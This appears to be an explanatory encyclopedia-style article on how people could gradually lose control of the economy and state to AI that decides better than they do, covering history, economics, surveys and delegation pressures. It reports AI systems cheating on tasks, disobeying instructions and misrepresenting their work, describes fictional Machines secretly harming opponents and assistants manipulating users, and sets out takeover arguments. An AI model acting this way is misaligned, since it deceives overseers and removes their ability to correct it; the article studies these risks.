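# Loss of human control over policy and the means of production if AI makes better decisions than people in every domain

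## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

In one scenario in the literature on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), people lose control because machines come to make better decisions than they do in every domain, from running a firm to setting national policy. People and institutions would then have good reason to let machines decide. After handing over enough decisions, they might no longer be able to direct the economy or the state, even if they were rich and no machine had ever attacked anyone. A reader who doubts that machines will become this capable can still ask what would follow if they did.

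The argument considers three stages. In the first, machines replace only some human work, and the problem is mainly financial. Some people lose wages and others gain, so a government can tax the gainers to compensate the losers. In the second, machines outperform unaided people at most mental work. Compensation still helps, but people have less and less to contribute, so some writers also propose human enhancement, which means raising people's mental abilities by biological or technical means, including brain-computer interfaces. In the third, machines make better decisions than anyone in every domain, including management, politics and strategy. It is then unclear whether either remedy would keep people in charge. Compensation gives people money but no say over what the machines do, and enhanced people who still make worse decisions than machines have the same reason as everyone else to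 defer to the machines.

### Terms

The scenario assumes that AI makes better decisions than people in every domain. This is close to what many writers call transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and so could automate all human labour if deployed. The two ideas overlap heavily because paid work includes making decisions, such as how to manage a firm. But the scenario also covers the decisions of voters and legislatures, much of which is not paid work.

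An economy's means of production are the land, energy, factories, robots and computing hardware that its output depends on, and the AI software that runs them. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Redistribution moves income or assets from some people to others through taxes, transfers or shared ownership. Its best-known form in debates about AI is universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. Universal basic capital would instead, or in addition, give everyone an equal stake in assets that earn income.

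Ownership is the legal right to an asset and its income, while control is the ability to decide what happens and have it happen, including the ability to reverse a decision. Shareholders in a large company collect dividends but do not choose which factory closes next year, though a manager who owns no shares may. The shareholders ultimately keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, because they can vote to replace the board. Effective authority lies with whoever's judgement settles the matter in practice, and shareholders who learn about the company mostly from its managers will often vote as the managers advise.

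Delegation to a machine creates the same gap. A person or institution keeps the formal authority but lets the machine make or carry out decisions. For example, a minister might sign every recommendation a machine produces because nobody in the ministry can improve on them. The minister still has full legal power, but has control only if refusing to sign is a real option.

Disempowerment, the loss of people's influence, also comes in degrees. It is relative when people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute when they can no longer secure their basic needs. Gradual disempowerment can lead to either. In this process, AI replaces people in many separate roles across the economy, culture and the state, and the combined effect is a loss of influence that nobody planned or coordinated.

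The power that the public loses might pass to a small group of people who command the machines, or to the machines themselves. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe a feedback loop that already favours a small group. The companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and research talent, which lets them build better products and gain more market share. If such a group held power, humans would still be in control, but the public at large would not. Who holds the power affects which remedies would work. Spreading ownership widely might weaken an elite but do nothing about machines whose decisions no owner can judge. Machines that obeyed their operators perfectly would make those operators more powerful than any previous ruling group.

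### No attack and no malice

Whittlestone and Clarke think a gradual loss of control may be more plausible than the most familiar scenario, a sudden takeover in which one system rapidly grows in intelligence, pursues aims that conflict with human ones and overpowers its makers. In the gradual scenario, people do not quite notice the loss until society depends almost entirely on AI and they can hardly take decisions back. This assumes that AI becomes capable enough for people to want to automate most of the economy's tasks, including running corporations, and that people do not understand the systems well enough to be sure of their alignment, the degree to which they do what people want. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of police forces that deploy AI to make communities safer. The systems raise the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding information about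 failures. If nobody notices until such systems are integral to society, correcting the problem may be very difficult or impossible.

That example still involves a kind of malfunction. The strict form of the scenario involves none, because it assumes that the machines' decisions really are better. The doubt is whether anybody could overrule them. Alignment and control are often treated as one goal, but some work on AI safety shows how they differ. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects dozens of published definitions of the "control problem" and condenses them into the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yet he also rejects a machine that follows orders to the letter, since orders can conflict, language is ambiguous and a literal reading can defeat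 the purpose. He reports the belief that a solution requires something more like an ideal advisor. Such an advisor might serve people very well, but they would already have handed it much of the judgement.

### Early history

The idea predates the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant creatures on earth. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He would probably be better off than before under "the beneficent rule of the machines", because the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. In the terms above, this is relative disempowerment, and it is comfortable only because people and machines need each other. Transformative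 AI would by definition remove that mutual need. Butler closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, "the mischief is already done". The letter is playful, but it contains a serious test of whether people have lost control of a thing, which is whether they could still manage without it.

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), benevolent supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052. As Deseret News (2026) recounts, they have ended shortages, famine and unemployment. When they begin to make small errors, the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by a movement opposed to them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, secretly doing slight harm to chosen opponents so that they can keep guiding humanity for its own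 good. Byerley stays in office throughout but learns that he has not been exercising his formal authority. The story is not evidence about real machines, but it isolates the case that matters here, in which people lose control even though the machines mean well and people prosper.

A year later the mathematician Alan Turing reached the same conclusion outside fiction. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they should be expected to take control at some stage. He mentioned Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* in making the point. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and almost certain to arrive within a millennium if it came at all.

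Turing said little about how the loss of control he expected would come about. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a mechanism that does not require machines to be cleverer than people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, started from checkers programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. People could in principle work out how such a machine chose its moves, but perhaps only long after the game, when their criticism would come too late to control it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal tells him what position his limbs are in. An operator may likewise have a working off-switch but lack the information to know when to use it. In Wiener's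 industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener also saw that people can own something without controlling it. They want a slave to be intelligent, to be useful, and also obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved in ancient Rome must have dominated their less intelligent owners. Roman law gave those owners about as complete a title as property law can give. Wiener did not assume that machines would make better decisions than people. He expected the brain to beat the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, though he thought that level would keep rising.

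The British statistician I. J. Good dropped that reservation. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Human control would then depend on the machine giving advice that people could not check for themselves. Good still favoured building one, and opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. A page of quotations at Roanoke College includes his remark that such machines "could even make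 useful political and economic suggestions". *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, quotes his incorrect forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the twentieth century ended.

The fullest early statement of the scenario comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and wounded many others in a seventeen-year bombing campaign against modern technology. The Washington Post published the manifesto in September 1995 (Woudhuysen, *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage from it in a book, where the computer scientist Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, found it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but quoted the passage at length because he saw some merit in its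 reasoning.

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do all things better than people. He expects people to drift into dependence on them, without handing over power on purpose or having the machines seize it. People let machines make more decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until the decisions that keep it running are beyond human ability. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide", and the machines are in effective control. If people do keep control, he expects it to belong to a "tiny elite" for whom everyone else has become superfluous. That elite might exterminate the rest, reduce their numbers through propaganda, or look after them like domestic animals.

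Nearly every later version of the argument has this structure, but none of its steps is logically necessary. People might decline better decisions in order to make their own. They might keep their institutions simple enough to understand, or maintain the means to run them without machines. Kaczynski gives no evidence that people would not do these things. Joy showed the passage to friends, and the computer designer Danny Hillis responded to a related prospect, the merging of people with robots, by saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant this calmly, but it is also a fair description of how drift would feel. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) criticized sensationalists for seizing on the Kaczynski extract when Joy mainly feared technologies that copy themselves.

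Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until biological humans could not afford to live. Moravec added that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Without such taxes, the outcome is absolute disempowerment, but even with them people may still be relatively disempowered unless they also decide what the robot industries do.

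The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) devote most of *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* to machines that replace workers, and they find that taxes can compensate the losers under plausible conditions. In a closing section that they call somewhat more speculative, they consider AI that surpasses general human intelligence. They describe two possible paths. Some people might enhance themselves, which could widen inequality enormously unless governments equalise access, or AI systems might develop separately from people and have their own objectives. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that these paths would converge, because the most enhanced people would differ so much from the rest that they would in effect be another species. On both paths, the more productive intelligences bid up the price of land and energy until unenhanced people can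 no longer afford to support themselves or the children they would like to have.

All of this happens through buying and selling. Korinek and Stiglitz set aside the "doom scenarios" in which an AI eradicates humanity. They assume that the social and economic system survives superintelligence and that property rights hold, though they concede that people might be unable to enforce those rights if the gap in intelligence grew too wide. They also note that an observer from another planet might not be able to tell whether people control Apple and Google or the other way round. They don't pursue the thought, and they write in a footnote that the political issues are a complementary and "maybe even more difficult" question beyond the scope of their paper.

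## Could machines make better decisions than people at everything?

The word "better" has a clear meaning once somebody has chosen the goal. If a machine and an engineer both forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity, the better forecast is the one closer to the actual figure. It is harder to judge whether the goal was well chosen. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much cheap power is worth compared with clean air, and no later event will show which of them was right.

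A carbon tax involves both kinds of decision. A government that plans to charge businesses for each tonne of carbon dioxide needs to know how far emissions would fall at each rate, which households would end up paying, and how firms might dodge the charge. Later data can confirm or refute forecasts on all these points, and a machine might well make them more accurately than a finance ministry. But the government also has to choose the rate. A common method is to estimate the damage that one more tonne will do and charge that amount. Much of the damage lies decades ahead, so economists convert it to a present value with a discount rate, *r*, often using this formula:

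*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, η is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate at which future people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later.

Suppose *g* is 1 per cent a year and η is 1. A government that gives future welfare full weight sets δ at zero, so its discount rate is 1 per cent, and £1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about £370 today. If another government sets δ at 2 per cent, its discount rate is 3 per cent, and the same damage counts as about £52. The first government values the damage about seven times as highly as the second, even if they agree completely about the climate and the economy. A machine could improve the estimate of *g*, but it could not work out δ from data, because δ expresses how much people alive now ought to care about people who come later. The same is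 largely true of η, which sets how far a gain to a poor person outweighs an equal gain to a rich one.

Some philosophers would object that moral questions have correct answers too, and that a superior mind could find them. The economist Jakub Growiec describes a version of this view in which sufficiently intelligent machines would come to understand an objective morality and obey it. He rejects it because he expects that machines, whatever their other goals, will by default seek resources and control. Even if he is wrong, people would have no independent way to check that a machine had found the right value of δ.

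In practice, people who hand over the choice of means often hand over the choice of goals too. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, older inventions that also process more information than any single mind can. People defended both as neutral ways of classifying and allocating things, until failures exposed the values built into them and led to regulation. He expects something similar to happen with machines. For example, a ministry that asks a machine for the "most efficient" carbon tax gets a number that depends on some value of δ, whether or not anyone in the ministry chose that value.

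The idea that AI could make better decisions than people in every domain therefore makes good sense for decisions about how to reach a goal. For decisions about which goals to pursue, it can mean at most that people find a machine's proposals more acceptable than their own. Whether that would give the machine any right to rule is a separate moral question.

### Could machines learn every task?

The theoretical case for machines that can do everything starts from a result about neural networks, the mathematical structures behind current AI. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network approximates the function within that margin. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, infers that networks could in theory perform any information-processing task arbitrarily well, given enough resources and training data. He adds that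 a decade of experience has shown that they perform a wide range of real tasks efficiently, and he considers it possible that they could perform all the intellectual functions of the human brain.

The mathematical result proves only that a suitable network exists, not how large it must be or whether training would find it. Korinek's condition about training data is much easier to meet in some domains than in others. A company can have a machine play millions of games of chess, or write millions of small programs and test each one. But a country might introduce a carbon tax once in a generation, and it never observes what would have happened without the tax. Politicians have no more data than this, so the shortage limits how good any decision-maker can become at national policy and gives people no particular advantage over machines.

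Machines would also have to make better decisions than people working together. As Danzig points out, much of the human intelligence that matters to society is collective. A machine that outperformed every individual economist might still do worse than a market in which millions of people act on what they know.

### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which Acemoglu (2023) retells in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*. Hayek argued that the facts a planner would need about people's preferences, priorities and productivity are scattered across society, and that prices let people coordinate without pooling those facts. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Hayek also held that markets discover or even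 create information, so nobody could collect all of it in advance. He concluded that decisions should be made by the people who know the local circumstances.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI and Harvard, reply that AI may remove this obstacle. Their slides for a workshop in September 2025 start from the principle that an organisation should put knowledge and decisions in the same place. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes two ways AI could change where decisions are best made. The first concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot write down. A supermarket manager may know from long experience how much bread to order before a public holiday. Headquarters has to leave the order to her because it cannot acquire what she knows. If software can learn the pattern from sales records, headquarters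 can own the knowledge and place the order itself.

The other change is a greater capacity to process information. Even if every shop had sent its full records to headquarters, nobody there could have read them all, but an AI system could combine them and coordinate the shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though they also describe choices and conditions that could still favour decentralisation. Goldfarb, discussing their paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that they are right to highlight the possibility that AI will centralise power.

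Their reply works better for knowledge that already exists than for knowledge people produce by trading and experimenting. Danzig notes that valid inferences about human activity depend on constantly updated data. Once headquarters places the bread orders, the manager stops learning from her mistakes, and the software may have nobody to learn from when the neighbourhood changes.

But even if Hayek's argument were entirely correct, machines could still replace human decision-makers. His argument favours local decisions over central ones, and a machine in every shop, with its own sensors and records, could make those. The only knowledge that seems bound to stay with people is what they themselves want, which machines do not yet simulate well. In a September 2026 report cited in *The Delegation Divide* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that AI-generated surveys consistently failed to match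 the results of human polls. Machines running an economy would still have to learn people's preferences from people, but they could do so without letting them decide anything except what to buy.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that machines will far outdo people at some of the skills that matter most in politics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that human limitations are severe enough in only a few real-world tasks for machines to far outperform people, as they do in chess. They argue that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people may already be close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act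 against their own interests.

Forecasting scores show how such a ceiling works. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 per cent will score 0.22, so perfect judgement gains very little. But the chance depends on what the forecaster knows. A machine that had read every local newspaper in a country might correctly put the same event at 95 per cent, and its average score would be about 0.05.

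Direct contests between people and machines are the natural test. In ForecastBench, a contest that Karger and colleagues set up in 2024, expert forecasters beat the best language model of the time, but the models of 2026 are far stronger. On the narrower question of which research ideas will work out, AI systems are in some situations more accurate than experts, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That counts against any general human advantage in forecasting, but a laboratory can test a research idea within weeks and produce many examples to learn from, while elections provide far fewer.

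There is more evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. Most groups could earn prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI was more persuasive than every group.

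| People doing the persuading | Shift they produced compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Persuasion tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI again, even after spending about eight hours with a tool that let them argue with it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They did as well as the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and shortened its messages. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full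 speed and 12 when slowed down.

This counts against the view that people are already about as persuasive as anything could be, since slow typing and limited recall of facts are human limitations, and nobody outside an experiment has to slow the AI down. It does not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote about persuading people to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment comes closest to testing that. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence. But giving away part of a pound that a researcher has just handed over is a small sacrifice. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's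 effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

Persuasion is also a different skill from making good decisions. In these experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when their partner had made inaccurate ones. People could therefore start following a machine's advice because it is persuasive, before it makes better decisions than they do.

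### Long tasks and open-ended work

Managing a firm or planning a policy takes months of connected work, so skill in single conversations or forecasts is not enough. The fullest evidence on longer tasks comes from the use of AI in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas systems in 2023 managed only tasks that took seconds. In one case, AI systems working on their own produced better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. AI companies also already delegate a lot of work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. That ratio doesn't measure how good the systems' decisions are.

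The same systems fail in ways that a competent employee would not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists cases of them disobeying instructions, cheating on tasks and misrepresenting their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people finish in hours or days.

Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it will complete a hundred-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent a step, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time. This helps explain how systems can improve quickly and still be unreliable, since a modest gain at each step makes much longer tasks possible. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never catches them. A system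 would do better if it checked its own work, and worse if it repeated the same misunderstanding at every step.

More capable systems should make fewer honest mistakes, but a system that cheats or misreports its results also corrupts the record that people would use to judge whether it decides better than they do. Programmers can at least run a program to see whether it works. A government that adopts a machine's industrial strategy may wait ten years for the result, and may then be unable to separate the strategy's effect from everything else that happened.

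This evidence doesn't rule out machines making better decisions than people in every domain, but it falls far short of showing that they could. It is strongest in fields where feedback is quick and easy to get. There is much less evidence for national policy and long-term strategy, where the scenario also requires machines to outperform people.

### What experts forecast

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about these prospects since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That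 year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. Respondents gave this an even chance by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. It has shrunk from 105 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but it is still very large.

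Growiec thinks the later date is unreliable. He argues that if machines can do all tasks, they can also make all managerial, political and strategic decisions, and that automating those decisions amounts to an AI takeover. He notes that many people think of AI as a controllable tool, and he suspects that some respondents choose a distant date partly because they are resisting the thought of a takeover. He expects full automation to come only slightly after machines can do every task, with some delay from high costs and legal restrictions.

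The gap between the two sets of answers could have less dramatic explanations. The post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* finds signs in the answers that most AI researchers have no clear and consistent predictions about AI. If so, small differences in wording could move their answers by decades. For example, "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does. Some respondents may also have predicted when employers would replace their workers, although AI Impacts asked only when it would be feasible. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, different participants answered the two questions, so the gap does not show that any one researcher gave contradictory answers.

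Growiec offers no direct evidence about what respondents were thinking. AI Impacts could test his explanation by asking about particular jobs. If respondents are reluctant to imagine machines in authority, the delay should be much longer for chief executives and government ministers than for lorry drivers. A similar delay for all three would suggest that the wording is the cause. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and framing may contribute.

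The sample also has weaknesses. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10 per cent and analysed 1,580 of those replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them.

Researchers also disagree about the technical route. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In it, 52 per cent thought that general human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 per cent thought that it already existed. A poll this small is weak evidence, but the spread of answers suggests that researchers do not agree on what they are forecasting.

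AI Impacts also asked researchers about the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. The question combined the two outcomes, so it did not measure how likely they think it is that people will lose control but continue to live comfortably.

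## Why would people hand their decisions to machines, and how far has it gone?

Even machines that made better decisions than people would control nothing until people let them decide, or until they found a way to decide without permission. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out how this could happen. In the title, "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and "inferiority" refers to people. The argument has five steps:

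1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give AI systems most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems can often take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their superior decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

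The claims about competence, delegation and manipulation are empirical, since events could confirm or refute them. The claim that people would then lose control is also empirical, but it assumes that people could no longer reverse the machines' decisions. If they could, machines could make most decisions and people would still have control. Only the claim that this future would be bad is a value judgment, so someone could accept all the other claims and welcome the result.

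In the strict form of the scenario, the machines are honest, and people hand over decisions because the results are better. The argument does not depend on manipulation, although some versions include it. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines AI assistants that manipulate their users' emotions and give them biased information until the assistants effectively control large corporations.

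AI Impacts adds that machines might be faster or cheaper than people, as well as better at thinking. A shop might let software set its prices even if a good manager would set them slightly better, because the software costs far less and can change every price each minute. People could therefore hand over many decisions before machines make better ones in every domain.

### The firm with a human chief executive

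The need for speed could also make people hand over decisions they would rather keep. Growiec imagines a firm that automates production at every level below the chief executive, who is still a person. She becomes the bottleneck and might slow the firm's operations by orders of magnitude. A competitor with an automated chief executive may then push the firm out of the market.

Suppose a firm needs 100 hours to notice a change in demand, work out a response, approve it and carry it out. The staff's work takes 95 of those hours and the chief executive's takes 5. Machines then learn to do any of this work 100 times faster.

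| Who does the work | Staff's part (hours) | Chief executive's part (hours) | Whole cycle (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Machines, with a human chief executive | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 |
| Machines only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

The chief executive used to account for 5 per cent of the cycle and now accounts for 84 per cent, although she works as fast as before. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

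1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at 0.95 and *s* at 100, the firm becomes about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only 20 times faster, because the chief executive would still take 5 hours. The rival without a human chief executive is 100 times faster than either firm was at the start.

A mild version of this has already happened at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human reviewers became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

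Speed matters most to a firm's survival where decisions follow one another quickly and each responds to what rivals have just done, as in share trading or online advertising. A mining company that chooses a new site every few years is barely affected if its chief executive thinks about the choice for five hours. A chief executive could also save her time for the most important decisions. If she took part in one cycle in fifty and left the others to machines, the average cycle would last 1.1 hours, and her firm would be only about 10 per cent slower than its fully automated rival.

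But the scenario assumes that machines make better decisions as well as faster ones. Even a firm that didn't need fast decisions would lose money, on average, when its chief executive overruled the machine. Owners who noticed this would have a reason to stop her, even if no competitor threatened them.

Growiec doubts that people's preference for human decision-makers would delay full automation. That seems plausible for a firm that makes washing machines, since most of its customers don't know who runs it. It is less plausible for courts and schools, where people may care who decides as well as whether the decision is good.

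### From one firm to a whole society

If firms did automate their managers, people might still direct the economy from outside as consumers, workers and voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this outside influence would weaken at the same time. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
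2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems needed people less, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
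5. Trouble in one system can spread to others. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence regulation, and then use the regulation to become wealthier.
6. If these systems drifted far enough together, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable to feed and protect themselves.

Much of the argument rests on the idea that social systems serve people because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it work mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay them mainly because she too is paid for useful work. People are therefore both the workers and the customers in most transactions. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and the labour share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If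 machines did the work, companies would no longer need human workers, and people without another income would matter less as customers too.

Kulveit and colleagues say that this kind of influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. For the same reason, nobody can check how much of people's present influence is of this kind and how much would survive without it, through laws, votes and property.

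They describe four economic pressures that would lead firms to replace people. One is competition. As in Growiec's example, companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that give AI more control.

A second pressure is that AI systems are easy to copy. A human accountant needs years of training, but a company with one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power, at any hour and in any country. It can also retrain them all far faster than it could retrain people. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that depend little on human staff. However, a thousand copies may also make the same mistake, a drawback that Kulveit and colleagues do not weigh in this part of their argument.

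Gaps in regulation add to these advantages. Employers must pay minimum wages, make social security contributions and meet safety standards, and governments tax what workers earn. Few equivalent costs apply to using AI systems, so a company may find a machine cheaper than a person even when the two are equally productive.

The remaining pressure is falling investment in human skill, which could begin before the machines are ready. A student who expects AI to read medical scans by the time she qualifies has less reason to spend ten years learning to do it, and hospitals have less reason to train her. If enough people reason this way, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have to rely on machines, even if the machines turn out worse than expected. Anthropic has raised a similar worry about how its own engineers will maintain their technical expertise as they use Claude more.

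So far, though, people with more expertise get better results from AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. By the strictest measure, novices succeeded in 15 per cent of sessions, while users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task succeeded in 28 to 33 per cent. Knowledge of the subject, such as accounting, helped more than the ability to program. The figures are rough, since Anthropic sells the tool and used its own model to rate both the users' expertise and their success. But they suggest that people who stopped learning because AI exists would, for now, also get less out of AI.

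People face related pressures outside work. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can offer patience, tutoring and advice that other people often don't have time to give. Once most people rely on AI in this way, life may become harder for those who refuse to use it, much as it is hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer.

### Dependence that people cannot undo

People could safely hand over many decisions if they could always take them back. Kaczynski expected them to become too dependent on the machines to do so, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how that might happen. AI systems first write emails and handle administrative tasks, then run complex projects, and later supervise whole departments and supply chains. Each step looks sensible because it saves time or money. But as business speeds up, people need more AI to keep pace with the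 AI already in use, and they lose the skills needed to take over again. The problem is worse for armed forces, because a country that withdrew AI from its military could not match its rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI with dependence on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption. The comparison supports their claim about dependence, but it also shows that people can depend on a system and still control it. Engineers understand the grid well enough to repair and redesign it, and governments decide who may run it and on what terms. People would lose control of an AI economy only if they could neither switch it off nor change how it worked. Whether they kept the skills to control it therefore matters more than how much they depended on it.

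OpenAI's researchers increasingly rely on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions entirely. Its members now spend the time on other improvements, but the company has given up a small human alternative to the agents.

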